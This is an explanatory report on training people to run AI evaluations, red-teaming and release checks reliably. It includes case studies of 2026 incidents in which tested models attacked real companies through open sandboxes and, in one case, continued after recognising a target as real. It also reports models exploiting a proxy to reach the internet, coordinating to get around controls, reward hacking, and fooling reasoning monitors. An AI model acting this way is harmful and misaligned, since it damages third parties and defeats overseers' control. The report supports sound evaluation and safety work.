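# Training people to run AI evaluations, red-teaming and safety procedures reliably

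## The work: evaluation runs, red-teaming and release checks

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release, and often again afterwards, to find out what the models can do, how they behave and whether their safeguards work. Outside organisations and governments also run tests. Software does much of the testing, but people choose the model, set up the machines, read the records and interpret the results, and they can make mistakes at any of these steps.

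An evaluation run is one execution of a test on an AI model, from setup to recorded score. In red-teaming, testers try to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that developers can fix the fault. A release check is a safety step that staff must complete before a model, or a change to one, reaches users.

### Who does the work

The laboratories that build AI models employ their own testers. There is also a small group of outside evaluators, described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It includes two non-profits: METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do unaided, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Contractors have begun to join them. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access much like an employee's.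 Governments also have teams. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has built up its staff since November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world.

Evaluation runs and red-teaming can happen in any of these places. Laboratory staff do most release checks because the company controls what it ships, and outsiders' findings serve as evidence for its decision. Few people are trained for this work. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

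### An evaluation run

Some evaluators test how well a new model carries out tasks on a computer. A model doing such tasks is called an agent, and it uses software tools over many steps, whereas a chatbot would answer a single question. METR runs these tests on a platform called Hawk, and *Running Evaluations*, a section of METR's Hawk manual, describes the evaluator's work well.

The evaluator first copies the exact name of the model version from the platform's list into a configuration file. In the same file, the evaluator has to declare every other model that the test may call, such as one that grades the answers or one that monitors the agent. Hawk cannot detect a grader that a task's author has specified in the task's own settings, so the evaluator has to know about it.

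The evaluator then configures the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, records what it does and computes the score. The evaluator lists the tasks, sets limits on time, messages and spending, and ties each piece of outside code to a commit, an identifier that always points to the same version. Without that identifier, each run installs the latest version, so two runs from the same unchanged file can use different code.

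Some of these settings directly affect the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking skill in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the top of the range. An evaluator who wants to know the most that a model can do therefore has to work at elicitation, which means bringing out the model's best performance in a test, and choose a harness and budget that allow it. Comparing two models requires keeping the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both.

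Then the evaluator isolates the environment. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes: the tools the model may use, the host machine and the network. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a sandbox on the Hawk platform starts with no internet access. At Hawk's standard security level, though, a task's author can allow access, and one setting on one component puts every component online except those explicitly cut off. Hawk does not probe the sandbox for escape routes or validate the settings before a hacking test. METR therefore tells evaluators to read the final settings themselves before any run where isolation matters, and to confirm that they permit only the intended addresses.

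Some model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers. METR's *Isolation Levels* warns that the sandbox's network rules do not govern those tools, even when the list is correct. METR advises treating switching one on as granting network access.

Most configuration errors appear only when a run starts, so METR recommends launching one small run and checking its status and logs before scaling up. In high-risk tests, a person can approve or reject the agent's actions live. That person also needs to know the two commands that end a run, one gracefully and the other immediately.

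The evaluator inspects the results by reading transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. Researchers reviewed 6,390 transcripts for UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty tool use among the quality problems. A model that declines a task, or whose tool breaks, scores badly for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Graders can also be at fault. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task. The model solved the customer's problem, but the score showed only that it had failed the test.

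The evaluator writes the report last. OpenAI asks for it to state the claim the test is meant to support, the exact system tested (including its settings, tools and safeguards), the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. Most of these details come from the morning's work, and an evaluator who did not write them down then may be unable to recover them.

### Red-teaming

A red-teamer's day is less predictable. Grey and Segerie's review of evaluation methods, *Safety by Measurement* (2025), describes red-teaming as the systematic attempt to elicit concerning behaviour. Testers start with the scope, which sets out the system they may attack, which safeguards are on, what sort of attacker they play, how much time and money they have, and what they must leave alone. METR's rule for hacking tests, for example, bars the agent from reaching the public internet or the surrounding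 infrastructure unless the terms of the exercise explicitly include them.

Testers then attack the safeguards, and much of this work is trial and error. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. By OpenAI's account, they then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom harness that maintained the pattern across conversation turns and applied it to the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. A tester who had only typed prompts by hand could have concluded only that the safeguards resist simple prompting.

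The testers record the configuration, method, effort spent and response for each attempt as they go. Without this record, the developer may not be able to reproduce a fault or confirm that it has been fixed.

Finally, testers rate severity. Success rate alone is a poor guide because an attacker can try again. If each attempt costs the same amount and succeeds independently with the same probability, the expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by that probability. An attack that works once in fifty tries at $2 a try costs $100 per success on average. A criminal group could easily afford that, but it might deter a bored teenager, so the rating depends on which attacker the test's scope specifies. It also depends on what the attacker gains, which this calculation leaves out. OpenAI notes that testers can also overstate how likely or severe a problem is if they allow themselves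 too large a budget.

### Release checks

Before a release, developers repeatedly test and fix the model, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR. Grey and Segerie describe company frameworks that turn some of the tests into "evaluation gates", which a model has to pass before work on it continues. Release checks come last and look the most clerical.

Suppose a company is about to release a new model to the public. The person on duty first confirms that the safeguards (the filters, monitors and blocking systems around the model) are on in the version users will reach, which may differ from the version the testers had. One way to check is to send a request that the filters should block, using the same route a customer would. The person on duty then gets approval from the people named in the company's rules, and makes sure that each of them had the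 final test results and approved the final configuration.

The checker also has to know when to halt a release. This is harder to judge when a filter fails once and then works on the second try than when a signature is missing, because everyone is waiting and the second result is an excuse to carry on. Companies can make the decision easier by settling beforehand which findings halt a release and whom the checker should call.

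### Routine steps and judgement-heavy tasks

Each of these days mixes two sorts of work. In a routine step, someone can write down the right action in advance and a second person can verify it. One example is tying code to a commit. Another is keeping the reference answers out of any file system the agent can read, which is on the checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents.

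A task is judgement-heavy when the right answer depends on weighing a case that no written step settles. One example is deciding which failures are spurious, meaning that they come from the setup and give no information about the model. METR (2024) specified three ways to handle a spurious failure (repair it and rerun the task, patch over it and continue, or count the run as a success) and had evaluators document failed runs so that a third party could review the decision. These procedures apply only after someone has judged the failure to be spurious.

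Checking whether a success is genuine can matter even more. A model may earn its score by reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then read the transcripts and found reward hacking among the successes, and OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted those runs.

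A single task can include both routine and non-routine work. Reading back a list of permitted addresses is routine, but deciding whether a test needs internet access at all may not be. Training by written procedure suits the routine work much better.

### Tacit knowledge

Even routine steps can be hard to teach because they often depend on tacit knowledge, which is what a skilled person can do but does not, or cannot, fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. In the usual example, a cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers slightly left, which brings the wheels back underneath. Most cyclists do this without knowing it, and learners still fall off after hearing the rule.

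Evaluators also rely on knowledge that they rarely state. On Hawk, an empty list of permitted sites does not always mean that the sandbox is offline. On some installations a separate program relays the traffic, and the sites it allows are listed in a different file. METR's manual documents this. An experienced evaluator elsewhere may know a similar quirk of another system and never mention it to a newcomer, because after some months it no longer feels like knowledge. This kind of knowledge goes unspoken only out of habit, and a patient questioner can draw it out. The sense that a transcript has gone wrong several pages before anything visibly fails is harder to put into words, more like a cyclist's sense of balance.

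UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* calls much of the infrastructure work behind large evaluations "invisible, rarely documented", and says every serious team develops it from scratch. The institute published its own methods to spare others the effort. Trainers can use such a playbook as starting material, but reading it doesn't give a newcomer experience of carrying out a run.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

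The psychologist James Reason supplied the vocabulary that most safety training uses for error. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a University of New Mexico medical course, quotes his 1990 definition of an error as an occasion when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its intended outcome and the failure is not due to chance. Reason separated failures of execution, which are slips and lapses, from failures of planning, which are mistakes. In a slip, a person carries out the right plan wrongly, and in a lapse, they forget a step. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarizes his scheme and explains that a mistake arises when a person picks the wrong goal or the wrong means, often for lack of knowledge.

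Slips, lapses and mistakes can all occur while someone isolates a sandbox. An evaluator who means to permit one site but pastes in the address of another has made a slip. One who intends to reread the final settings, but takes a phone call and launches without doing so, has had a lapse. One who chooses the network setting "bridge" because they assume it only connects the parts of the sandbox to one another has made a mistake, since on Hawk that setting opens the whole internet. Rereading the file more carefully would not catch this mistake, because the file contains what the evaluator wanted.

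Any of these can happen without an error message. Companies base release decisions partly on the results, so an unnoticed wrong score can contribute to the release of an unsafe model. A capable agent in a badly isolated sandbox can also act on real systems while its operators believe it is only being tested, as happened in 2026.

Training is most effective against mistakes. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls training based on good procedures the key to avoiding them. It says training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which are common in well-practised work because the person no longer has to concentrate, and it lists relying on training to deal with them as a common pitfall. Better design does more to prevent slips and lapses. For instance, Hawk warns the user about outside code with no fixed commit, and an organisation can turn that warning into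 a refusal so that the check depends less on whether the evaluator is tired.

HSE distinguishes errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a procedure. Violations are usually well-meant attempts to get the job done, and they call for a different remedy, such as rules that people can actually follow. Evaluators routinely work under time pressure, which HSE counts among the conditions that make human failure more likely. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an outside evaluator, told NPR that outside evaluators often have 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the company's Astra model, although a voluntary standard in the field says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut back the scope of its assessment and in the end had four days.

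## How a setup error let AI models reach real companies in 2026

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real companies while being tested on their hacking skills. Irregular, an Israeli firm that AI developers hire to assess new models before release, supplied the test environment in each case. A setup error had left environments that should have been sealed connected to the internet, so the models did not have to escape to reach the companies. In Anthropic's case, nobody noticed for months.

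### What happened in Anthropic's tests

The most detailed early account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, posted on 30 July 2026. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring it applies to its released products, because it wanted to measure what the underlying model could do.

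The incident that Anthropic judged the most serious in July involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that matched a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. The model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack.

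Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers install code from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

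### How the companies found out

An incident at OpenAI led Anthropic to discover the breaches. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which accounted for six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The earliest of the six dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. By the time of its post, it had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

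That first search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, in a set of runs that also had internet access. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after being unable to abort its task. This raised the count to seven runs and the longest delay before discovery to about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and no other case of similar or worse severity turned up.

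Irregular told OpenAI about a related incident on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that the prompt had also ruled out internet access and that a fictional target's name had again matched a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it.

Meta's disclosure followed within days. A letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the disclosure to 5 August and names the model as Muse Spark 1.1. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service.

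Google confirmed its case in September. According to a news report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026), the hacks took place in May and the victims included three companies. The Israeli business newspaper Globes described two failures in its Hebrew article *הישראלי שבלב פריצות מודלי ה־AI*: the model found a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target, and Irregular's environment had an unplanned route to the internet. Google's models reportedly stopped on their own once they recognised that a site was real.

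### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August. It said that internet access had been "unintentionally made available" and attributed the match between the fictional name and a real domain to human oversight. It also said that an assessment usually involves thousands of simulations across several models, with a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Irregular had disabled the affected evaluation, and it promised better monitoring, more manual review and clearer communication with customers about each setup.

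Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave more detail at a conference in London on 3 November. He attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported, and said that because of a misunderstanding the "isolation guards were not set up as they were intended". He called the fix very straightforward and said the company had solved the problem the same day. If the fault was that easy to fix, it is hard to explain why it lasted so long.

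Bloomberg noted that Lahav had still disclosed few technical details. Critics had made the same complaint in August. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular's post had no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures and no criteria by which outsiders could verify improvement. The post also had no total count of incidents. It does state that the affected third parties were notified, so The Record appears to be mistaken in reporting that Irregular had not said whether it notified them.

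The two firms' accounts also conflict. Irregular traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and treated the later disclosures as the same underlying issue, but Anthropic wrote that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Woodward commented that incidents can share a root cause and still be separate. Irregular's post concentrates on the name match, so the public knows much less about how the network came to be open, although all of these breaches depended on the network being open.

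### Where a person could have caught the error

The handover between the two firms was the first chance to catch the error. Anthropic has documented that a misunderstanding with Irregular left the connection open and that neither firm knew of it until late July. Neither firm has published what each side believed, whether they had a written specification, or whose job it was to close the network. Someone could probably have found the fault by comparing the prompt, which ruled out internet access, with the network settings, which permitted it, but perhaps nobody had that task. Irregular now plans to document the setup and assumptions of each challenge and agree them with the customer.

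The public accounts do not make clear whether this error was a lapse or a mistake. An engineer could have known that the test required isolation and forgotten to switch it on, which would be a lapse, or believed that the customer wanted internet access, which would be a mistake. Irregular considers internet access necessary for some realistic tests. Lahav spoke of both an error and a misunderstanding. The distinction matters for training because the remedies differ.

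A test of the isolation could have revealed the open connection in either case. The evaluator tries to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and expects the attempt to fail. The instructions would fit on one page. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every route to the internet before the runs would have helped it find the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. None of the firms has said whether anyone ran a connection test. A test of the live environment ought to have found the connection, so probably either nobody ran one or somebody tested a different configuration from the one the models used.

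Before each evaluation, Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to verify that the sandbox is isolated, to have the model itself look for ways out under close human supervision and with no internet connection, and to confirm that the challenge can be solved. The last check is relevant because in two of the July incidents the model looked online after failing to reach its simulated target. A person who had worked through the exercise first might have met the same obstacle, although Anthropic does not explain why the targets were hard to reach.

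The prompt also needed checking. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope. It now wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, but a false claim about the environment can give the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

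Checking the fictional company name was another chance to prevent harm. Irregular normally checks that such names do not overlap with real companies or websites. It said that its initial review missed this domain, which was not widely known, and warned that new domains can later match a name chosen earlier. Woodward saw these as three different causes (a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing), and Irregular had not said which one applied. The remedy depends on the cause. Irregular proposes to repeat the check before each run, which helps if someone registered the domain after the evaluation was designed. If the domain already existed, the original search needs to be more thorough. Software can look up whether a domain is registered, so an engineer need not remember to do it.

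A better name check would probably have prevented some of the breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It would not have stopped the Mythos 5 package or the research model's scan, because neither model was following a matching name. Closing the network would have stopped them all, so the isolation test deserves more of a trainer's attention.

Reading the transcripts was the last opportunity to catch this fault, but was poorly suited to it. Anthropic says both firms could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that for most evaluations it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The transcripts did contain evidence, since Opus 4.7 had written in all four runs that its target was real. But the runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each, and Irregular says the trouble usually began after hundreds of turns.

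The incidents were also rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500. If 1 transcript in 10,000 contains a breach, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has slightly less than a 10% chance of seeing one, and would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. A reviewer looking for any sign of internet access, not just a breach, might notice the problem sooner. Attempting one connection before the first run would have taken far less work than reviewing transcripts.

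Irregular argues that these logs are unusually hard to monitor because a hacking test involves a lot of suspicious activity by design, and existing tools flag the legitimate attacks too. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this was essentially Irregular's job, and that the company should have solved the problem before selling the service.

UK AISI caught a related problem within days, compared with months in the Irregular cases. It had deliberately given models internet access for an evaluation that began on 25 July, and some of them went beyond the permitted scope. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within roughly an hour. This monitoring used network traffic, which does not depend on how a model describes its situation. Anthropic later found that some of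 its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitors treated this as evidence that no real harm was occurring.

### Why correct setup would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. By September it had partly changed its mind. It had re-run the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. It withdrew its confident claims about what the models had believed, but still held that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented the incidents.

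In the Hugging Face incident, the test environment gave the models no direct internet access, according to OpenAI (2026). They could install software packages only through an intermediary server that OpenAI ran internally. The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. An evaluator who compared every setting with the specification would have passed the environment as correct. A security engineer might have questioned the design because the intermediary server was itself connected to the internet, but reading the settings would not have prompted that judgement about risk.

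People still had chances to limit the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared ways around the controls. Anthropic now asks its partners to check that tasks are solvable, to address the same behaviour, but a test meant to find the limits of a model's ability will always include some tasks that may be beyond it.

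Information also did not reach the people inside the company who needed it. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. Their staff rebuilt the affected server, the hacking tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access. OpenAI has not said how the May observation was recorded or who received it. A rule that any unexpected network access halts the tests and is reported to a named person might have brought the problem to light six weeks earlier, though that is conjecture.

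## How often people err in routine steps, and what checks catch

Neither Irregular nor its customers have published how many test environments staff set up correctly during the months when some were open to the internet, so nobody can calculate an error rate for that failure. Nuclear engineers have worked on the general problem of estimating human error since the 1960s. Their method, human reliability analysis, identifies the ways people can fail at a task and estimates the probability of each. Trainers can use it to judge roughly which steps need attention and how much a second person's check helps.

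### Estimating the probability of an error

A human error probability is the number of errors on a step divided by the number of chances to make one. If evaluators launch 1,000 runs and forget to reread the final network settings in 10 of them, the probability of that error is 0.01.

Most steps have no such count, so analysts borrow figures from similar work. The standard source is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed in 1983 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), is the most widely used of its kind, according to Boring and Gertman's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (2016).

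An analyst using THERP starts by choosing the failure to study. For an isolated sandbox, it might be that the agent can reach the internet when the run begins. The analyst watches people do the job, breaks it into subtasks and looks up the error probability for the closest match to each one in the handbook's tables. The tables are for ordinary conditions, so the analyst may multiply a probability by as much as 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the person's experience. The analyst makes a further adjustment if the outcome of one subtask affects another. The analyst then draws a tree with two branches at every subtask, one for success and one for failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding up the probabilities of the paths that end in failure gives the total probability of failure. Finally, the analyst recommends changes that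 would lower the total.

People can omit a step (an error of omission) or do it wrongly (an error of commission). In a companion guide from 1983, the NRC tells analysts to consider both for every step. Errors of commission include picking the wrong control, moving it the wrong way and acting out of order. The NRC also tells analysts to talk to the operators, because the written procedure may not describe what they do. In the guide's worked example, one operator cools the reactor from memory, although the task has a written procedure. He knows the procedure so well that he cannot think of a situation in which he would need to look at it.

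In the figures that analysts usually quote from the final handbook, a person who ticks off each item on a list of more than ten omits any given item with a probability of 0.003. The probability is 0.01 if the list has no boxes to tick or the person uses them incorrectly, and 0.05 if the person should be using the written procedure but isn't. Boring and Gertman also give a range of 0.003 to 0.01 for each operation in routine repetitive work. The handbook gives a probability of 0.1 that a second person checking routine work with a written list will miss an error. Swain's simplified version of THERP, developed in the mid-1980s, also assumes that an attempt to catch and correct an error fails one time in ten.

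### What the figures imply for a setup of 40 steps

If configuring and isolating a sandbox takes 40 steps, and the evaluator omits each one independently with probability p, the probability of at least one omission is 1 − (1 − p)^40. With a check-off list, p is 0.003, so this probability is about 11%.

An omission survives a check only if the evaluator makes it and the checker misses it. If the checker is independent, and neither sees nor relies on the evaluator's result, the probability of an uncaught omission at each step falls from 0.003 to 0.0003 (0.003 × 0.1). About 1.2% of setups still contain an omission.

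A checker who relies on the evaluator catches much less than an independent one. THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, and each level above zero raises the probability of a second failure once the first has occurred. If an independent checker misses a fraction P of omissions, a checker with high dependence misses (1 + P)/2. For P = 0.1, that is 55% of omissions.

| How the evaluator works | Omission probability per step | At least one omission, no checker | With an independent checker | With a highly dependent checker |
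|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks off each item on a written list | 0.003 | 11% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Uses a written list without ticking items off | 0.01 | 33% | 3.9% | 20% |
| Does not use the written procedure | 0.05 | 87% | 18% | 67% |

Low and moderate dependence, the two intermediate levels, are less damaging. Their formulas, (1 + 19P)/20 and (1 + 6P)/7, give miss rates of about 0.15 and 0.23. If the evaluator uses a check-off list, 1.7% of setups would still contain an omission after the check under low dependence, and 2.7% under moderate dependence. Under complete dependence the checker catches nothing, so the share stays at 11%.

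On these numbers, a manager should make sure that people use the checklist before paying for a second person to check their work. When an evaluator works alone and ticks off every item, 11% of setups still have an omission, compared with 18% when the evaluator ignores the procedure and an independent checker reviews the work.

Dependence can arise even when nobody is careless. Boring and Gertman give the example of operators under stress who defer to the shift supervisor on decisions they would normally make themselves. A junior evaluator may do the same when a senior colleague reads out the list and says "done" after each item. Two people can also share a wrong belief, such as that an empty list of permitted sites on Hawk always means an offline sandbox. Asking the checker to concentrate harder would not help, but it would help to give the checker the test specification and access to the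 live environment, hide the evaluator's ticks, and have the checker try to connect to an outside address.

Even the instruction to check can be ambiguous. At the plant in the NRC's example, "verify" meant looking at a piece of equipment and correcting it if necessary, so an operator who found a valve wrongly closed had to open it. An AI company might prefer the checker to report a wrong setting without fixing it, so that the evaluator learns of the error and the team can count it. Either rule can work, but the fault will remain if the checker only looks and the evaluator expects corrections.

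The calculation assumes that all 40 steps are equally likely to go wrong, which is rarely true, and that errors are independent. An interrupted evaluator may skip several steps in a row, in which case fewer setups contain omissions, but those that do contain more of them. The calculation also excludes errors of commission, such as pasting a wrong address into the right field. Some omissions matter more than others. If only three of the 40 steps affect isolation, an evaluator with a check-off list omits at least one of those three in about 0.9% of setups.

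### How far nuclear-plant figures transfer

In the draft that the NRC put out for comment in 1980, Swain and Guttmann warned that most of their probabilities were "derived data". They had extrapolated some from measurements on related tasks, a few of them only marginally related, and had supplied others from their own judgement. They had not studied the use of computer systems. They also repeated a comparison by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who likened such a book to a surgical handbook for a ship's captain, which allows the captain to do quite a lot, although some operations need a surgeon.

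The estimate is very uncertain even for nuclear plants. The final handbook gives the 0.003 figure an error factor of 3, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.009. Over 40 steps, that means about 4% to 30% of setups would have at least one omission. A trainer should treat the 11% as an order-of-magnitude estimate and put more trust in comparisons between ways of working.

The figures may well be too optimistic for AI evaluation. The NRC's guide calls error probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 very low relative to those in other industries. Reactor operators hold licences and work with the same equipment for years, whereas an evaluator may meet a new version of the software every few weeks. One advantage of software is that a small trial run exposes some errors, such as a missing file, with very little effort, though it does not reveal an open network.

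Boring and Gertman use a concert pianist to show what happens when an analyst applies an error rate to the wrong kind of task. By their count, the first movement of Mozart's piano concerto K. 453 has 3,996 critical keystrokes. At 0.003 to 0.01 errors per operation, the soloist would play 12 to 40 wrong notes in every performance. A professional pianist has rehearsed one fixed sequence many times and hears a wrong note immediately. Someone who isolates a sandbox twice a month has had far less practice and may never learn that a setting was wrong.

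Working conditions can change an estimate more than the choice of starting figure does. The NRC's simplified SPAR-H method, published in 2005, starts from an error probability of 0.001 for carrying out an action and 0.01 for a diagnosis. The analyst then multiplies by factors for eight conditions, including time, stress and the quality of the procedures. For an action, having only just enough time multiplies the probability by 10, a poor written procedure by 5 and low experience by 3. Together they multiply it by 150, which would give 0.15. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, the method applies a correction that keeps the answer below 1:

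probability = (N × F) / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

Here N is the starting probability and F is the product of the factors. With N = 0.001 and F = 150, the result is about 0.13, or one error in eight attempts. SPAR-H describes control rooms, where operators may have minutes to act, so an evaluator with four days instead of five should not simply multiply by 10. The method still suggests that the handbook's 0.003 does not fit a novice working from a bad procedure against a deadline.

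Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Introduction* describes a method that sorts errors in software development into diagnosis, omission and commission and assigns them probabilities from THERP. Software development is closer to an evaluator's work than control-room operation is, but using the probabilities for software does not show that they are accurate there. For a newer method, the NRC has collected error data from simulators, experiments and industries outside nuclear power, along with additional expert judgement.

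An evaluation team can replace the borrowed figures with its own fairly quickly, because a setup of 40 steps offers 40 chances to err. An auditor checks completed setups against the list and counts the omissions. If there are none in 300 chances, or about eight setups, the team can be 95% confident that the average omission probability is below 0.01. Lowering that bound to 0.003 takes about 1,000 chances without an omission, or 25 setups. Both conclusions are weaker if errors cluster in a few setups or the auditor misses some. An average can also hide one step that people often forget, so the team should count omissions of isolation steps separately.

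### Checklists and double checks in hospitals

The best-known tests of checklists and second checkers come from medicine. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist. Staff read items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The death rate fell from 1.5% in the 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% in the 3,955 afterwards, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

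The study also measured omissions more directly, by tracking six safety measures such as giving antibiotics on time and confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Staff carried out all six in 34% of operations before the checklist and 57% afterwards, so they still left out at least one in 43% of operations. The study had no comparison group, so other changes during the same months may account for part of the benefit.

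*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found that checklists had almost no effect on deaths or complications. The province had required hospitals to report publicly on their use of the checklists. The study covered more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before adoption with the three months after. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the result for deaths was compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth.

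Many Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial that the checklist had probably failed for this reason. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and local teams introduced the checklist and trained their colleagues. Ontario's hospitals responded to a mandate, and the province did not require them to train staff as teams. Ontario's hospitals also started with much lower death rates, which left less room for improvement. The two studies cannot separate these explanations.

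A randomized trial supports the idea that how a checklist is introduced matters. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the surgical checklist to departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% across about 4,500 procedures, but the fall in deaths across both hospitals was not statistically significant. The lesson from surgery for trainers is that a manager who counts completed forms learns little about whether anyone did the work.

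The evidence on double-checking medication is weaker. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of nurses checking each other's work before giving a drug, and found too little good evidence to conclude that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Among doses that required a second check, those that got one were not significantly less likely to contain an error than those that did not. Hardly any of the checks were independent. In most, the first nurse had told the second what to expect, for example by stating the dose before the second had worked it out. Under THERP, these checkers would count as dependent, so the finding fits the arithmetic above, although nobody measured how dependent they were.

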